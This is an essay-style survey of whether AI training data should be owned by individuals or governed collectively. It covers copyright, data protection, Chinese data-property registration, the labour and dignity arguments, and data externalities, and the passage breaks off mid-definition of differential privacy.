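# Individual and Collective Ownership of AI Training Data

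## What training data is and what owning it means

Training data is the set of examples a machine-learning system learns from. For a chatbot these are mostly texts; other systems learn from pictures, sound, computer code or medical records. People produced most of this material, usually for purposes unrelated to AI, and the companies that build AI models gathered it in enormous quantities, often without asking. People disagree about whether those who produced it own it, and what ownership would entitle them to. In the individual framing ("my data"), training data belongs to the individuals who made it or whom it describes, or they should at least control it. In the collective framing ("our data"), it belongs to a group, a public or humanity as a whole, or such a body should at least govern it.

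### Where the data comes from

Developers of general-purpose AI models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the sources this summary must cover, including publicly available datasets, private datasets, data scraped from websites, user data, and synthetic data, which another AI model generated.

Scraping means running a program that visits web pages and copies their contents. The best-known scraped collection is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) points out that rival AI companies all reuse it and similar public collections, even while they spend more and more on their own data. Most large-scale training still relies on such mass collection, with little regard for the licences on the original works, according to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026).

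Companies also buy training data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) compiles publicly recorded deals from 2020 to 2025. OpenAI agreed to pay the newspaper publisher News Corp more than $250 million over five years. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the money evenly with the authors. Google pays the forum site Reddit $60 million a year for posts that Reddit's users wrote. Companies get other data without paying money for it. People use a free or cheap chatbot, and the terms of service allow the company to train on their conversations. Hospital records, bank records and similar data are mostly kept in closed databases, which hold a huge amount of data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas estimate that large models have used less than 0.01 percent of the world's data, although those models have taken in much of the public internet.

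Anyone whose writing, images, behaviour or personal records end up in training data is a contributor, and contributors' situations differ widely. A novelist's book may turn up in a training set. A plumber may answer a stranger's question about a boiler on a public forum, which then sells its archive. A hospital may pass a patient's chest scan to a firm building a diagnostic tool. Speakers of a small language may record their elders telling stories so that the children can learn the language, then find that a speech-recognition company wants the recordings.

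### From examples to weights

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* was one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if *p* was one in a hundred, it is about 4.6. The program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A diagnostic model learns in much the same way, with a scan as the input and a radiologist's finding as the right answer.

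Training leaves a set of numbers called weights. The plumber's answer changed many of them by tiny amounts, and millions of other posts changed the same ones. The model therefore learned patterns, such as how people explain boilers, rather than storing each post as a file.

Sometimes, though, the model stores the passage itself. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested how likely various models were to continue a passage with exactly the next 50 tokens of the original. The likelihood varied enormously by book and by model. The versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 with 70 billion weights, which Meta released for anyone to download, appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few. Other models had memorised only particular passages, perhaps because those passages also appear in many other places. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction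 risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counted near-copies as well and found higher risk in larger models. It also found *The Great Gatsby* far more heavily memorised than *Orlando*, a novel published only three years later. So a novelist who knows that a model was trained on her book still cannot tell whether it has stored much of the text. This matters in law because, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Report on Copyright Issues*, the Office takes the view that weights can contain copies of works the model has memorised, even if nobody can read the text off them directly.

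### Ownership as a bundle of rights

In everyday speech, ownership is a single link between a person and a thing. Lawyers and philosophers more often describe it as a bundle of separate rights to use a thing, exclude others from it, take income from it, transfer it and destroy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of a building in a historic district, whose owner may run it as a shop or a hotel but may not knock it down. She still owns the building, even though she has no right to destroy it. Some theorists object that property really is a relation between a person and a thing, and that dividing it into separate rights hides its importance to a free society. Many of those who accept the bundle view also rank the right to exclude above the other rights.

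Ownership of training data is better understood as a bundle of rights, because different parties already hold different rights in it. Reddit obtained rights over its users' posts through its terms of service, and it sells access to those posts. Someone in the plumber's position can still use his own words wherever he likes, but he gets no share of the revenue.

Data is also nonrival, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up, unlike land or a car. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give the examples of location histories, medical records and driving data. When a company trains on a novel, the novelist still has her manuscript, but she may lose a fee, a market or the power to refuse. Nonrivalry has practical limits. Once the questions in a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) leak into training data, the test becomes much less useful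 to everybody, an effect that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas class as a kind of rivalry. Somebody also has to host a dataset, document it and defend its licence. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this upkeep runs short even though the information does not, which is why rules for sharing data are still needed.

Who holds the bundle is a further question. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a review of research on fisheries, forests and pastures, distinguish four regimes:

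- **Private property:** a person or a firm may exclude everyone else. A publisher's archive is an example.
- **Common property:** a defined group holds the resource, keeps outsiders out and makes rules for its own members. The language community could hold its recordings this way.
- **State property:** a government decides who gets access and on what terms, as with a census or a public hospital system's records.
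- **Open access:** no one may close the resource off, and anyone may take from it.

Terms for shared ownership vary. Feeny and colleagues call the group regime "communal property", while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "common property" for things like parks, which any member of society may use. A more harmful confusion is between common property and open access, which Ostrom and Hess, two leading scholars of shared resources, count among the main confusions in the debate. The biologist Garrett Hardin's pasture, which every herder overgrazes until it is ruined, was open access. But groups with rules and the power to exclude others have often sustained such resources.

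The property regime in law can also differ from the one in practice. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957, and villagers who had managed them lost control. The state could not police the forests, so people took what they could and deforestation sped up. In 1976 the government began experimenting with returning forests to communities. The web has a similar gap between law and practice. Authors hold copyright in most of what they post, but crawler operators have for years treated nearly all of it as open access.

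### Control, payment and a say

People who say they own their data may want different things. Some want control, which is the power to allow or refuse a use and to withdraw the material later. Some want payment. Others want a say in what the finished model is for, who can use it and at what price.

A person can have payment, control or a say in how a model is used without having the others. A novelist who receives half of a $5,000 licence fee has payment, while a patient who gets her scan removed from a dataset has control but no money. Ordinary property in an input does not include a say in how the product is used. A company that sells steel to a bridge-builder, for example, gets no vote on the toll. The language community might still care most about having a say. Its members could be content to share the recordings for free and still object to a model being used to sell their language back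 to them or to help the police listen in.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* found that 31 percent of AI practitioners, but only 4 percent of the public, favoured being able to use copyrighted material without consent. This shows that people want some control, in that they want to be asked first. It does not show whether payment would satisfy them or whether they would rather have a vote.

### What the law covers

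No general law makes anyone the owner of "data". Most rights over training data come from two bodies of law, each of which covers part of the corpus.

Copyright protects original expression, such as the wording of a novel, for a limited period. It does not protect facts or ideas. It clearly covers the novelist's work, though courts are still deciding whether training infringes her right. The plumber probably has copyright in his phrasing, but not in the fact that a certain valve sticks. The patient has no claim as an author, since she did not make the scan. A storyteller or whoever ran the microphone may hold some rights in the recordings, but a very old tale has no living author, and nobody holds copyright in a language.

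Data protection law gives rights to the person whom data describes, whoever wrote it down. It covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, describe the law as a set of procedural rights. People can learn that an organisation has collected their data, see it, correct it, have it deleted, move it elsewhere or object to its use. Consent is the strictest of the six legal grounds for using personal data under the European rules. A company may instead rely on its "legitimate interest", which gives it far more room. A scan with the patient's name on it is personal data, but properly anonymised body-scanner data falls outside these rules. King and Meinhardt note that the broader right to privacy can still apply to such anonymised data. Each identifiable speaker in the recordings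 has data protection rights over her own voice, but the community as such has none.

Even where both laws apply, they do not together confer ownership. Data protection law, for example, gives the patient no general right to income from her scan. Kamp and Weinbaum argue in *From property to power* that modern data laws provide for rights and accountability rather than ownership. They also argue that property categories fail to fit ordinary examples, such as a single credit card transaction, which a buyer, a shop and a bank all helped to create. Plenty of material falls under neither law, including old books out of copyright, tables of measurements and anonymised records. In practice, whoever holds such data tends to control it. Jones and Tonetti observe in *Consumers should own their data* that firms in the United States typically own by default the data that customers generate in dealing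 with them.

China deliberately divides data ownership into separate rights. The *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2022) call for one right to hold data, another to process and use it, and a third to operate data products commercially. For personal data, companies must stay within what the individual has authorised, and blanket authorisations are not allowed. An April 2026 draft of the registration rules, published in English in China IP Law Update's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026), makes the three rights independent of each other and lets several parties hold the same right over the same data at once. This suits data because it is nonrival, so one party's use does not prevent another's. Under the draft, a company that lawfully scraped public forum posts could register rights to hold and use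 them without displacing the forum's own rights.

The final rules followed on 1 July 2026, according to Legal Daily's *国家数据产权登记服务系统上线试运行* (2026). People's Daily's *全国统一的数据产权登记制度正式实施 数据流通交易“有证可依”* (2026) reports that the national register opened on 11 September and published 56 certificates on its first day.

It is not yet clear how much weight such a certificate carries in court. The best evidence comes from a separate scheme for processed datasets, run by China's intellectual property office. *Data as Intellectual Property* (Huang, Fan and Song, 2026) describes a dispute between two companies over about 200 hours of a 1,505-hour collection of recorded speech. The courts treated the certificate as initial evidence that the plaintiff had obtained its data lawfully and awarded 100,000 yuan under unfair-competition law, but they did not recognise a new exclusive right. In Zhejiang, one of the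 most active provinces in that scheme, businesses made up 91.9 percent of registrants in a 2025 survey. The draft national rules let individuals register too, but so far the certificates seem to serve the firms that process data far more than the people it came from.

### The two framings

The individual framing starts with the people behind each item in a training set, such as a novelist or a patient whose lungs appear in a scan. On this view, a company that wants to use their data should ask each of them, however large the dataset, and they may agree, refuse or name a price. Existing law already supports this to some extent, since it gives authors and data subjects individual rights. Jones and Tonetti also make an economic case. They argue that firms hoard data for fear of competitors, whereas consumers who owned it would weigh their privacy against the gains from selling it widely, with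 results close to the best achievable. People who hold this view need not be hostile to AI, and many would gladly license their work if asked.

The collective framing considers the corpus as a whole. A model can explain a boiler because thousands of people have explained boilers, in a language that none of them invented, and removing any one explanation would change very little. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* argues that the training materials account for most of the models' value, and that large language models could not exist without this shared stock. If so, the natural owner, or at least decision-maker, is the group that built the stock. That group may be a community of speakers with its own archive, a nation or everyone alive. On this view, its members should share in what the models earn and in decisions about their use, though a contributor who objects can be outvoted.

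## Arguments that training data belongs to individuals

A contributor who calls training data hers may mean that she made it, that it is part of her, or that she needs legal title before any company will bargain with her. These arguments rest on different premises and do not all support the same rights. For example, she may sell the data if she owns it because of her work, but perhaps nobody should be able to buy it if it is part of her person.

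### The labour argument

The argument from labour goes back to Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689). The English philosopher believed that God had given the earth to everyone in common, and he wanted to explain how one person could come to own a piece of it without asking everyone else. Applied to training data, his argument runs:

1. Each person owns her own labour.
2. Someone who mixes her labour with something unowned comes to own the result, provided she leaves "enough, and as good" for others.
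3. Contributors produced training data by their labour, out of materials that nobody owned.
4. Therefore each contributor owns the data she produced.

Few people dispute that we own our labour, and owning it means we can sell it in advance. Locke held that the turf a servant cuts belongs to the master. By the same reasoning, a newspaper owns what its salaried reporters write, and a reporter's claim to part of a licence fee depends on her contract.

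The claim that mixing creates ownership is weaker. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why mixing something you own with something you don't isn't just a way of losing what you own. For example, someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and does not come to own the sea.

The labour argument for owning a novel withstands this objection fairly well. Locke thought that labour accounted for nine-tenths of the value of the useful things we get from the land, and in most cases ninety-nine hundredths. The share must be at least as high for a novel, since its raw material is a language that anyone can use for free. The argument supports the plumber's claim to his answer about boilers much better than it supports a claim to the finished AI model, because his answer was one small influence among millions on the model's weights, much like the juice in the sea.

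Locke's condition about leaving enough for others does little to limit individual claims to training data, because data is nonrival. A novelist who owns her novel takes no words away from other writers. But an AI company can also appeal to nonrivalry, since copying her novel leaves her with the manuscript.

A company can also use Locke to argue that it owns the data it has gathered. Locke held that acorns become a person's property when he picks them up, and a company that has crawled, cleaned and sorted billions of pages has done similar work. Samuelson (2000), in *Privacy As Intellectual Property?*, observes that firms which have spent time and money compiling personal data may well think of it as theirs. But on Locke's account, gathering creates a title only to things that were common beforehand, so taking acorns from a neighbour's sack is theft. The two sides disagree about whether the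 web's contents were common in this sense, so the company's labour can't settle who owns the data.

### Data as labour

The remaining premise is that contributors worked to produce the data. This is obviously true of novelists, and several writers have tried to extend it to nearly everyone else. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed the idea in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), and the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed a labour market for data in *Radical Markets* (2018). *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff et al., 2018), a short paper that Lanier and Weyl co-wrote, argues that the digital economy treats data as capital that companies created by observing willing people, and so neglects what users did to create it.

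Lanier and Weyl's idea of work is broad. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a summary of that paper, they include tagging a friend in a birthday picture, telling a voice assistant to skip a song and reviewing a barbershop. A working definition published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute covers any activity that produces digital records useful for generating capital. This includes Reddit posts such as the plumber's.

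These writers' case is more economic than Lockean. A few companies buy most of the data, which makes them monopsonists (buyers with little competition), so they keep the price low and buy less than would be best for everyone. Users who earn nothing have little reason to produce better data, and the money they might have earned stays with the companies. Lanier and Weyl also hope that paid data work could give people an income and a source of meaning if AI displaces many existing jobs.

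Proponents of individual ownership acknowledge that users get something in return for their data, such as free search or email. They doubt that this is the best exchange available, because users never had the bargaining power to negotiate it. Many other contributors, such as novelists whose books were scraped for training sets, did not receive even a free service in return.

Samuelson wrote before the debate over AI training data, but one of her points weakens the argument about incentives. Copyright and patents exist to encourage people to make things, but most personal data already exists without a property right to encourage it. Incentives are therefore no reason to pay people for their old posts, though they may be a reason to pay them for new ones.

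Much data is also a by-product of other activities, and calling its production work seems strained. Someone whose phone sends location data to a mapping company while she drives to the dentist is not working for that company. Defenders can answer that effort is a poor test of work, since an employer pays a night guard whether or not anything happens. They can also draw a comparison with housework. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li et al., 2021) reports an argument by feminist scholars that the labour behind data science, including the labour of generating the data, has been hidden and undervalued in much the same way. If so, the fact that people don't think of an activity as work is weak evidence that it isn't. Even so, the guard and the person doing housework give up time they could have spent on something else, whereas the driver gives up no extra time because she was going to the dentist anyway.

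A better reply is to ask only that the law treat clicking like work, without claiming that it is work. Labour law protects employees largely because they bargain from a weak position, and so do users. But this argument does not support ownership, since a steelworker gets wages and safety rules but does not own the steel. Lanier and Weyl ask for both a "minimum data wage" and rules that shift ownership of data to users, and the comparison with employment supports only the wage. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, notes that lawyers can turn labour into capital quite easily, as when partners in a firm take a share of the profits instead of a salary. However, that requires a partnership agreement, which chatbot users don't have.

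### The dignity argument

The argument from dignity does not depend on anybody having worked:

1. Data about a person is an extension of that person.
2. Nobody may treat an extension of a person as an object to use or trade. Others may use it only on terms that she continues to control.
3. Training an AI model on personal data treats it as such an object.
4. Therefore each person should control the data about her, and should not be able to sell that control or sign it away.

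*Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) calls personal data "rights-laden emanations of the person" and argues that the law should protect it as a human right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already includes a right to data protection. Samuelson traces the European attitude to personal data partly to the Nazi era, when extensive government and private records helped the Nazis round up Jews and seize their assets efficiently.

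Some data is more an extension of a person than other data. A diary or a recording of someone's voice plausibly is one, but a plumber's post about a sticking valve is less so because it is mostly about the valve.

Anonymised records are a harder case, because removing a person's name mostly ends the wrong if it lies in exposing her, but changes nothing if it lies in turning her into raw material. Viljoen thinks that Shoshana Zuboff, a prominent critic of businesses built on surveillance, objects to turning people into data at all, whatever anyone later does with the data. Data protection law does not go that far, because it stops applying once a record is properly anonymous.

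The ban on selling can protect people even though it takes an option away from them. Samuelson writes that if privacy is a civil liberty, it may make no more sense to turn personal data into property than to let people trade their votes. A ban on selling votes also protects voters from being pressured to sell them.

Still, an unqualified right to refuse to share data can harm other people. Viljoen gives the example of contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone who believed tracing violated her medical liberty could withhold her data, and if enough people did so, the system would work less well for everyone. The right is the same whether the data would go to a health authority or an advertiser.

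It is also unclear how well the argument applies to training. Critics developed it largely against profiling, where a company predicts what a person will do and acts on the prediction. A diagnostic model that has learned from a patient's scan need not make any predictions about her. The argument applies fully when a model memorises someone's personal details or imitates her voice, but it seems to me much weaker when her record has only slightly changed a general pattern the model learned.

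### Selling and refusing to sell

The labour and dignity arguments both conclude that data belongs to the individual, and people often use them together. However, they conflict over whether she may sell it. Under the labour argument, she may sell her data like any other product of her work, whereas the dignity argument rules out a sale because it treats the data as an extension of her person.

Viljoen calls the two camps "propertarian" and "dignitarian", and finds that neither can answer the other's complaint. Propertarians are angry that companies get rich on data they did not pay for. They want companies to pay, but accept that the companies will go on recording people's lives. Dignitarians object to both the recording and the trade in data, so they can't offer contributors a share of the money.

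Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues accept that personal data is now a factor of production, so somebody has to decide who gets the proceeds, but they reject payment as a substitute for dignity. Their attempt to address both concerns is reasonable, but it needs some legal form.

One possible form of individual ownership splits the bundle of rights, as authorship law has long done. In Europe and many other places, authors can sell copies of their work and still keep moral rights in it. As Samuelson describes them, these include the right to be named as the author and to object to changes that would harm the author's reputation. For example, a sculptor can make the owner of a sculpture remove red ribbons from its neck. Some countries add a right to decide when to publish and a right to withdraw published copies. In France, authors can't waive their moral rights by contract.

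Samuelson considered a similar moral right for personal data. Its appeal is that people could enforce it against companies they had never made a contract with, including most companies that train on scraped data. She was not optimistic, because American law has resisted moral rights even for artists. She thought Europeans might object to the idea too, because the doctrine rests on the special status of authorship. A strict dignitarian would not be satisfied either, since data would still be exchanged for money.

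### The bargaining argument

Someone could reject everything above and still want individuals to own their data, simply because owners are in a better position to negotiate:

1. Companies take data without negotiating because people have no clear title to it.
2. If people had a clear title they could refuse, and companies would have to offer terms that people would accept.
3. The resulting deals would give people more control and more money, and would discourage companies from collecting data that does more harm than good.
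4. Therefore the law should give individuals title to their data.

Viljoen separates three claims in proposals for individual data ownership. The control claim is that legal title makes clear who decides what happens to the data. The market efficiency claim is that bargaining leads to an outcome where no change could help one person without hurting another. The redistribution claim is that paying people for their data spreads the digital economy's wealth more widely.

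Samuelson explains the efficiency argument this way. A company that collects personal information gets the full benefit of using or selling it but bears little of the loss when it reaches the wrong people, so the company collects too much. If it had to buy the information, it would collect less. People could also choose their own terms. One person might sell facts about her hobbies but not about the associations she belongs to, and another might sell nothing. People would also have less reason to lie on forms.

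The premise that people lack legal title to their data is true of the patient but not of the novelist, who held copyright from the start. Crawler operators still did not ask her permission. HarperCollins could charge for its books because it had rights to license, so title has some value. But HarperCollins is a large company with lawyers, and so is Reddit, which gets paid for the plumber's posts.

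Much therefore depends on the second premise, that legal title to data would make companies offer acceptable terms. Viljoen doubts this because there are few buyers, and they know far more than the sellers about what the data is worth. The sellers are scattered, and each holds data worth almost nothing by itself. They don't yet think of themselves as a group, and data collection is so painless that it is unlikely to provoke them into organising. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues would probably agree with much of this, since they call for more competition, regulation and a data labour movement as well as a change in ownership.

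Someone would also have to run the market, and Samuelson credits Kenneth Laudon as one of the few advocates to have thought about how. In 1996 Laudon proposed a National Information Market, in which people would deposit their data with a local bank. The banks would sell pooled "baskets" of data on an exchange and pass on the proceeds, minus a fee. Everybody would have an account number for tracking sales, and using someone's information without permission would be a crime. Viljoen warns critics not to rely too heavily on how cumbersome this sounds, because online advertising already handles billions of near-instant auctions.

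I find the doubts about control and efficiency more serious. People are bad at pricing their own data, partly because nobody knows how it will be used. In Viljoen's example, people who tagged their friends in online photos in 2009 could not have known that by 2019 companies would use such photos in facial-recognition products for the police. Solove, in *Privacy as Property?*, adds that a company might use data more freely once it can say it bought the data. Payment also encourages people to share more, which on Viljoen's wider theory exposes others who resemble them. Redistribution could therefore reduce people's control over data.

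Samuelson also argues that we usually create markets to allocate scarce goods, but personal data is abundant, and the scarce thing is privacy. Governments have used property rights to make something scarcer, as when they issue a limited number of pollution permits and let companies trade them. That works because the permits can be transferred freely, but people who care about privacy don't want their data to be transferred freely.

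A well-paid lawyer can turn down $50 for her medical records, but someone behind on rent may not be able to. Viljoen expects payment to make privacy even more of a privilege than it is now. A defender of payment can answer that poor people also take the worst jobs, and we respond with minimum wages and safety rules rather than by banning paid work. The defender can add that companies already collect poor people's data without paying for it. That is a fair reply to someone content with the current situation, but not to someone who wants to stop the collection, because offering money makes it harder for poor people to say no.

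### Data with several owners

Several people often have a plausible claim to the same item of data, although each item discussed so far has had one owner. A group photo may show five people and have been taken by a sixth. In the language community's recordings, one person holds the microphone while another tells a story she heard from her grandmother. Kamp and Weinbaum mention a more everyday case, a credit card transaction.

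To show how much of the value of bread comes from labour, Locke counted the work of the ploughman and the baker, and also of those who broke the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough. He did not conclude that the lumberjack owns part of the loaf. Presumably the lumberjack had sold his timber. Most contributors to training data never sold what they contributed, so their overlapping claims have not been settled by sale, as such claims usually are.

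The law already handles joint ownership of other things, such as houses owned by couples and songs owned by their co-writers. A right to use data is even easier to share because data is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it doesn't prevent another's.

A right to refuse is hard to share when owners disagree. If a storyteller agrees to let a speech-recognition company use a recording and the person who recorded it refuses, only one of them can get their way. Two owners can probably talk it over, but a forum thread might have four hundred participants. If every participant has a veto, hardly anyone can use the thread. If some can be overruled, individuals no longer have full control over their data.

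### Signing the title away

People who owned their data could also lose that ownership by clicking "I agree". Samuelson expected companies to demand that people sign over every right they had in their data. The seller might then have no say over how the buyer, or any later buyer, used it. The seller might not even be able to sell the same data to a second company, which would have to get a licence from the first. Giving buyers this much control works well for used cars, but for personal data it could leave people worse off than if they had never owned it.

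In *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data*, Schwartz (2004) replies that property need not be so easy to give away. He thinks opponents of property in data assume an all-or-nothing kind of ownership that the law has never consistently applied. American copyright law, for instance, lets authors cancel a transfer of their rights after a set number of years, regardless of the contract's terms. A federal appeals court called this right inalienable in a case about the comic-book hero Captain America.

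Schwartz proposes a limited property right that he calls "hybrid inalienability". A person may hand over her data for an initial purpose, but any unrelated use, and any transfer to an unaffiliated company, requires new, explicit consent. For example, a telemarketer that sells her *Star Trek* memorabilia may use her details to process the order and for related purposes, but must ask again before passing them to an unaffiliated company. She can't waive this requirement by giving blanket consent in advance.

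The restriction also stays attached to the data, so it binds later recipients who never dealt with her. Schwartz therefore wants a property right and not just a contract, which binds only the people who made it. He adds four supports: default rules that force companies to disclose their terms, a right to leave, damages that deter abuse, and institutions to police the market.

Samuelson had anticipated something like this. She agreed that a more limited grant would ease the problem, but thought that if property needs so many restrictions on sale, another kind of law might work better. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Schwartz does have a good point against those who would ban the trade in personal data outright. Companies already trade it, and he argues that refusing to recognise property in it at best preserves a level of privacy that most privacy advocates consider inadequate.

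AI training creates a difficulty that Schwartz had no reason to consider in 2004. A restriction can follow a record from one database to another, but once a model has learned from the record, there may be no separate item for the restriction to attach to. His rule is therefore most useful before training, when someone still has to ask for permission.

### Facts, patterns and the freedom to learn

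Other critics think individuals shouldn't own this material because nobody should. According to Samuelson, the traditional view in American law is that no one can own information as such. The lawyer Lothar Determann titled a 2018 article *No One Owns Data*. Intellectual property is a limited exception, meant to encourage people to create and publish more works. A property right in personal data would have nearly the opposite purpose, which is to restrict the flow of information.

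One argument about published work compares training to human learning. Plumbers learn from other plumbers, and novelists read many novels before writing one, but neither owe a fee for what they learned. If patterns and facts belong to no one, and training extracts patterns and facts, then a company that trains on published work seems to have taken nothing anyone owned.

Even if facts and patterns are free for anyone to use, one can still object to how a company obtains them. Unlike a person reading a book, a company has to copy the text to train on it, and copyright lets authors control copying. Some models also retain more than patterns, as the tests on memorised books showed.

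Human learning and model training also differ greatly in scale. Someone who reads a novel a week for sixty years finishes about 3,100. A trillion tokens, which is only part of a large training run, is about as long as seven million novels. A person who learns to write from those 3,100 becomes one more competitor for the novelist, while a model can write for millions of customers at once.

I don't think scale by itself shows that anyone's property has been taken. A million people who read library books do nothing worse than one person who reads them. Scale does change the effect on the author's income. This may be an excellent reason to compensate her, but it is based on harm and would no longer apply if the model turned out not to hurt her sales. The argument about copying is about ownership, but it is narrow, because copyright covers the plumber's wording and not what he knows about valves.

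The freedom to learn applies much less to private records, such as scans of a patient's lungs, because it protects people who learn from what others have published.

### The novel and the scan

The novel is close to an ideal case for the labour argument. Its author worked on it deliberately, perhaps for years, using a language that remained available to everyone else. Her main problem is the one raised by Locke's servant, since she may already have sold the relevant rights to her publisher. If her contract is too old to mention AI, she and the publisher may disagree about who can license the book for training.

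The dignity argument also applies to a writer who is willing to sell her work. She may want credit, or may not want a model to produce mangled versions of her chapters under her name. Moral rights fit the wish to prevent mangled versions fairly well. Credit is harder to arrange, because the model has learned from a huge number of books and no particular sentence comes from hers.

From the patient's point of view, the labour argument gives ownership of a medical scan to the wrong party. The patient lies still for a few minutes while a radiographer operates the machine, and a radiologist interprets the image. Both are salaried, and Locke held that the turf his servant cut belonged to him, so by his reasoning the scan belongs to the hospital. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect patients by insisting that data is labour.

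The dignity argument is much stronger in the patient's case, as long as the scan can be linked to her. The bargaining argument is awkward because she is ill and needs the scan today. If she could freely sell her title to the scan, the hospital could put the transfer on the admission form, and she would probably sign it. Under Schwartz's rule, the hospital could use the scan to treat her but would need her separate agreement before giving it to an AI company.

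Samuelson's own proposal, which borrows from trade secret law, would achieve something similar without any property right. A consultant who learns confidential facts about a client's business may use them only for the job, even if the two never discussed the matter, because both understand why the client disclosed them. People who give information to their doctors have a similar understanding. Under American law, a patient whose doctor reveals her medical history to a prospective employer may already be able to sue for breach of contract or privacy, although she does not own the information.

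A rule of confidence like this would give the patient most of the control she might want from ownership, but no income. If she also wants part of the profits from the diagnostic tool, she can't rely on her labour, and the dignity argument rules out a sale. She would have to appeal to the redistribution claim, that people who help create something valuable should share in the proceeds. Everyone else whose scan was used to train the tool could make the same claim.

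## How one person's data reveals other people

If enough patients share their medical records, a company can work out what sort of people tend to get a disease. It can then use another patient's age, job and location to make a good guess about her, even if she withheld her own records. Economists call this a data externality, an effect of one person's data sharing on people who took no part in the decision. It is the main structural objection to the individual framing, because a right to withhold her data does little for a patient if other people's data reveals much the same thing.

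Viljoen points out in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* that someone who lets a genetic-testing company analyse her DNA also reveals information about her biological relatives, none of whom agreed to it. People can expose their friends too. About 270,000 people downloaded an app that passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Through their social networks, the firm obtained the profiles of about 87 million Facebook users, more than 300 for every download.

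### Adam's tattoo

Viljoen's main example involves two strangers and is based on a real test that privacy activists reported in 2018. The FBI gave nineteen companies and academic groups pictures of tattoos from thousands of prisoners and arrestees, to develop software that identifies people by their tattoos and recognises gang tattoos. Viljoen imagines a company, TattooView AI, that sells such software to the police. Officers photograph a tattoo on a prisoner called Adam. The software learns from the picture, and the police later detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

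In this version, individual rights might work. Adam had no choice about the photograph. If he had a right to refuse, he would probably use it, and that would also protect Ben.

Viljoen then changes the story so that Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He posts pictures of his tattoos on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping this will help identify other members. TattooView buys the website and trains its software on the pictures. Adam has agreed to everything and approves of the result, but the police still detain Ben.

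Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical. Contracts, consent forms and privacy law all deal with this relation. The relation between Adam and Ben is horizontal. It links people who share some feature, whether or not they have met or dealt with the company. Paying Adam for his pictures, or giving him a right to stop anyone using them against him, would improve the vertical relation but do nothing for Ben. Ben can't protect himself by guarding his own data, because he never supplied any, and a picture from anyone else with that tattoo would have worked just as well for the police.

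Police officers learned to recognise gang tattoos long before they had software, and nobody thought that Ben had a claim over what they knew. This is a fair reason not to treat every inference as a wrong, and Viljoen doesn't. She thinks the use of data is wrong when it creates or worsens unjust relations between people, such as racial oppression. In her example, Alice installs a doorbell camera and shares its alerts with neighbours and the local police. The camera also films two people who live nearby, Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, without their agreement. Both might benefit from a safer street, but Cara runs a greater risk that an alert will lead to violence against her, and Alice's agreement with the camera company doesn't account for that risk.

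### Predicting the people who refuse

The economist Kasy, in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, describes the mechanism more formally. Suppose each person *i* has a sensitive characteristic *Y*ᵢ, such as an illness, and some publicly visible features *X*ᵢ, such as age and occupation. A company collects *Y* from the people willing to share it. It then finds the set of weights β that best predicts their answers in the equation

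*Ŷ*ᵢ = *X*ᵢ · β

where *Ŷ*ᵢ is the prediction for person *i*. Once the company has β, it can put in the visible features of someone who refused and get a prediction for her too. It never needs her answer.

In the simplest case there is only one feature, a trait that people either have or lack. Suppose 1,000 people with the trait share their data and 800 of them have the condition. Then β is 0.8, and the company estimates an 80 percent chance that someone with the trait who refused to share data has the condition. If one of the 1,000 withdraws, the estimate changes by less than 0.1 percentage points. It becomes 79.98 percent (799 out of 999) if that person has the condition and 80.08 percent (800 out of 999) if not.

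Even a mass withdrawal may change little. If 900 of the 1,000 people left at random, the remaining 100 would still usually give an estimate within about eight points of 80 percent. People could distort the estimate if they coordinated. If 600 of the 800 with the condition left, only 200 of the remaining 400 would have it, and the score would fall to 50 percent. But each person's departure would have almost no effect on its own, so she would have little reason to leave unless she expected the others to leave too.

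The calculation assumes that refusers resemble sharers. If people with the condition are more likely to refuse, the true figure for refusers is above 80 percent. Even if the assumption holds, the score is wrong about one refuser in five. An employer who rejects everyone with the trait therefore turns some people away for a condition they don't have, and they can't show this while keeping their data private.

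This problem comes from statistical learning, which looks for patterns across people and makes up most of machine learning. Kasy notes that the problem does not arise when an office applies a fixed rule to each person's own data. For example, a council that gives a discount to every household below a certain income learns nothing about one household from another's form.

### What differential privacy protects

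Engineers have a well-developed technique for protecting people who contribute to a dataset, called differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork defined in 2006. It adds random noise to whatever a company computes from the data, so that nobody can tell much about any one person's record from the result. Formally, take two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in a single person's record. A randomised procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

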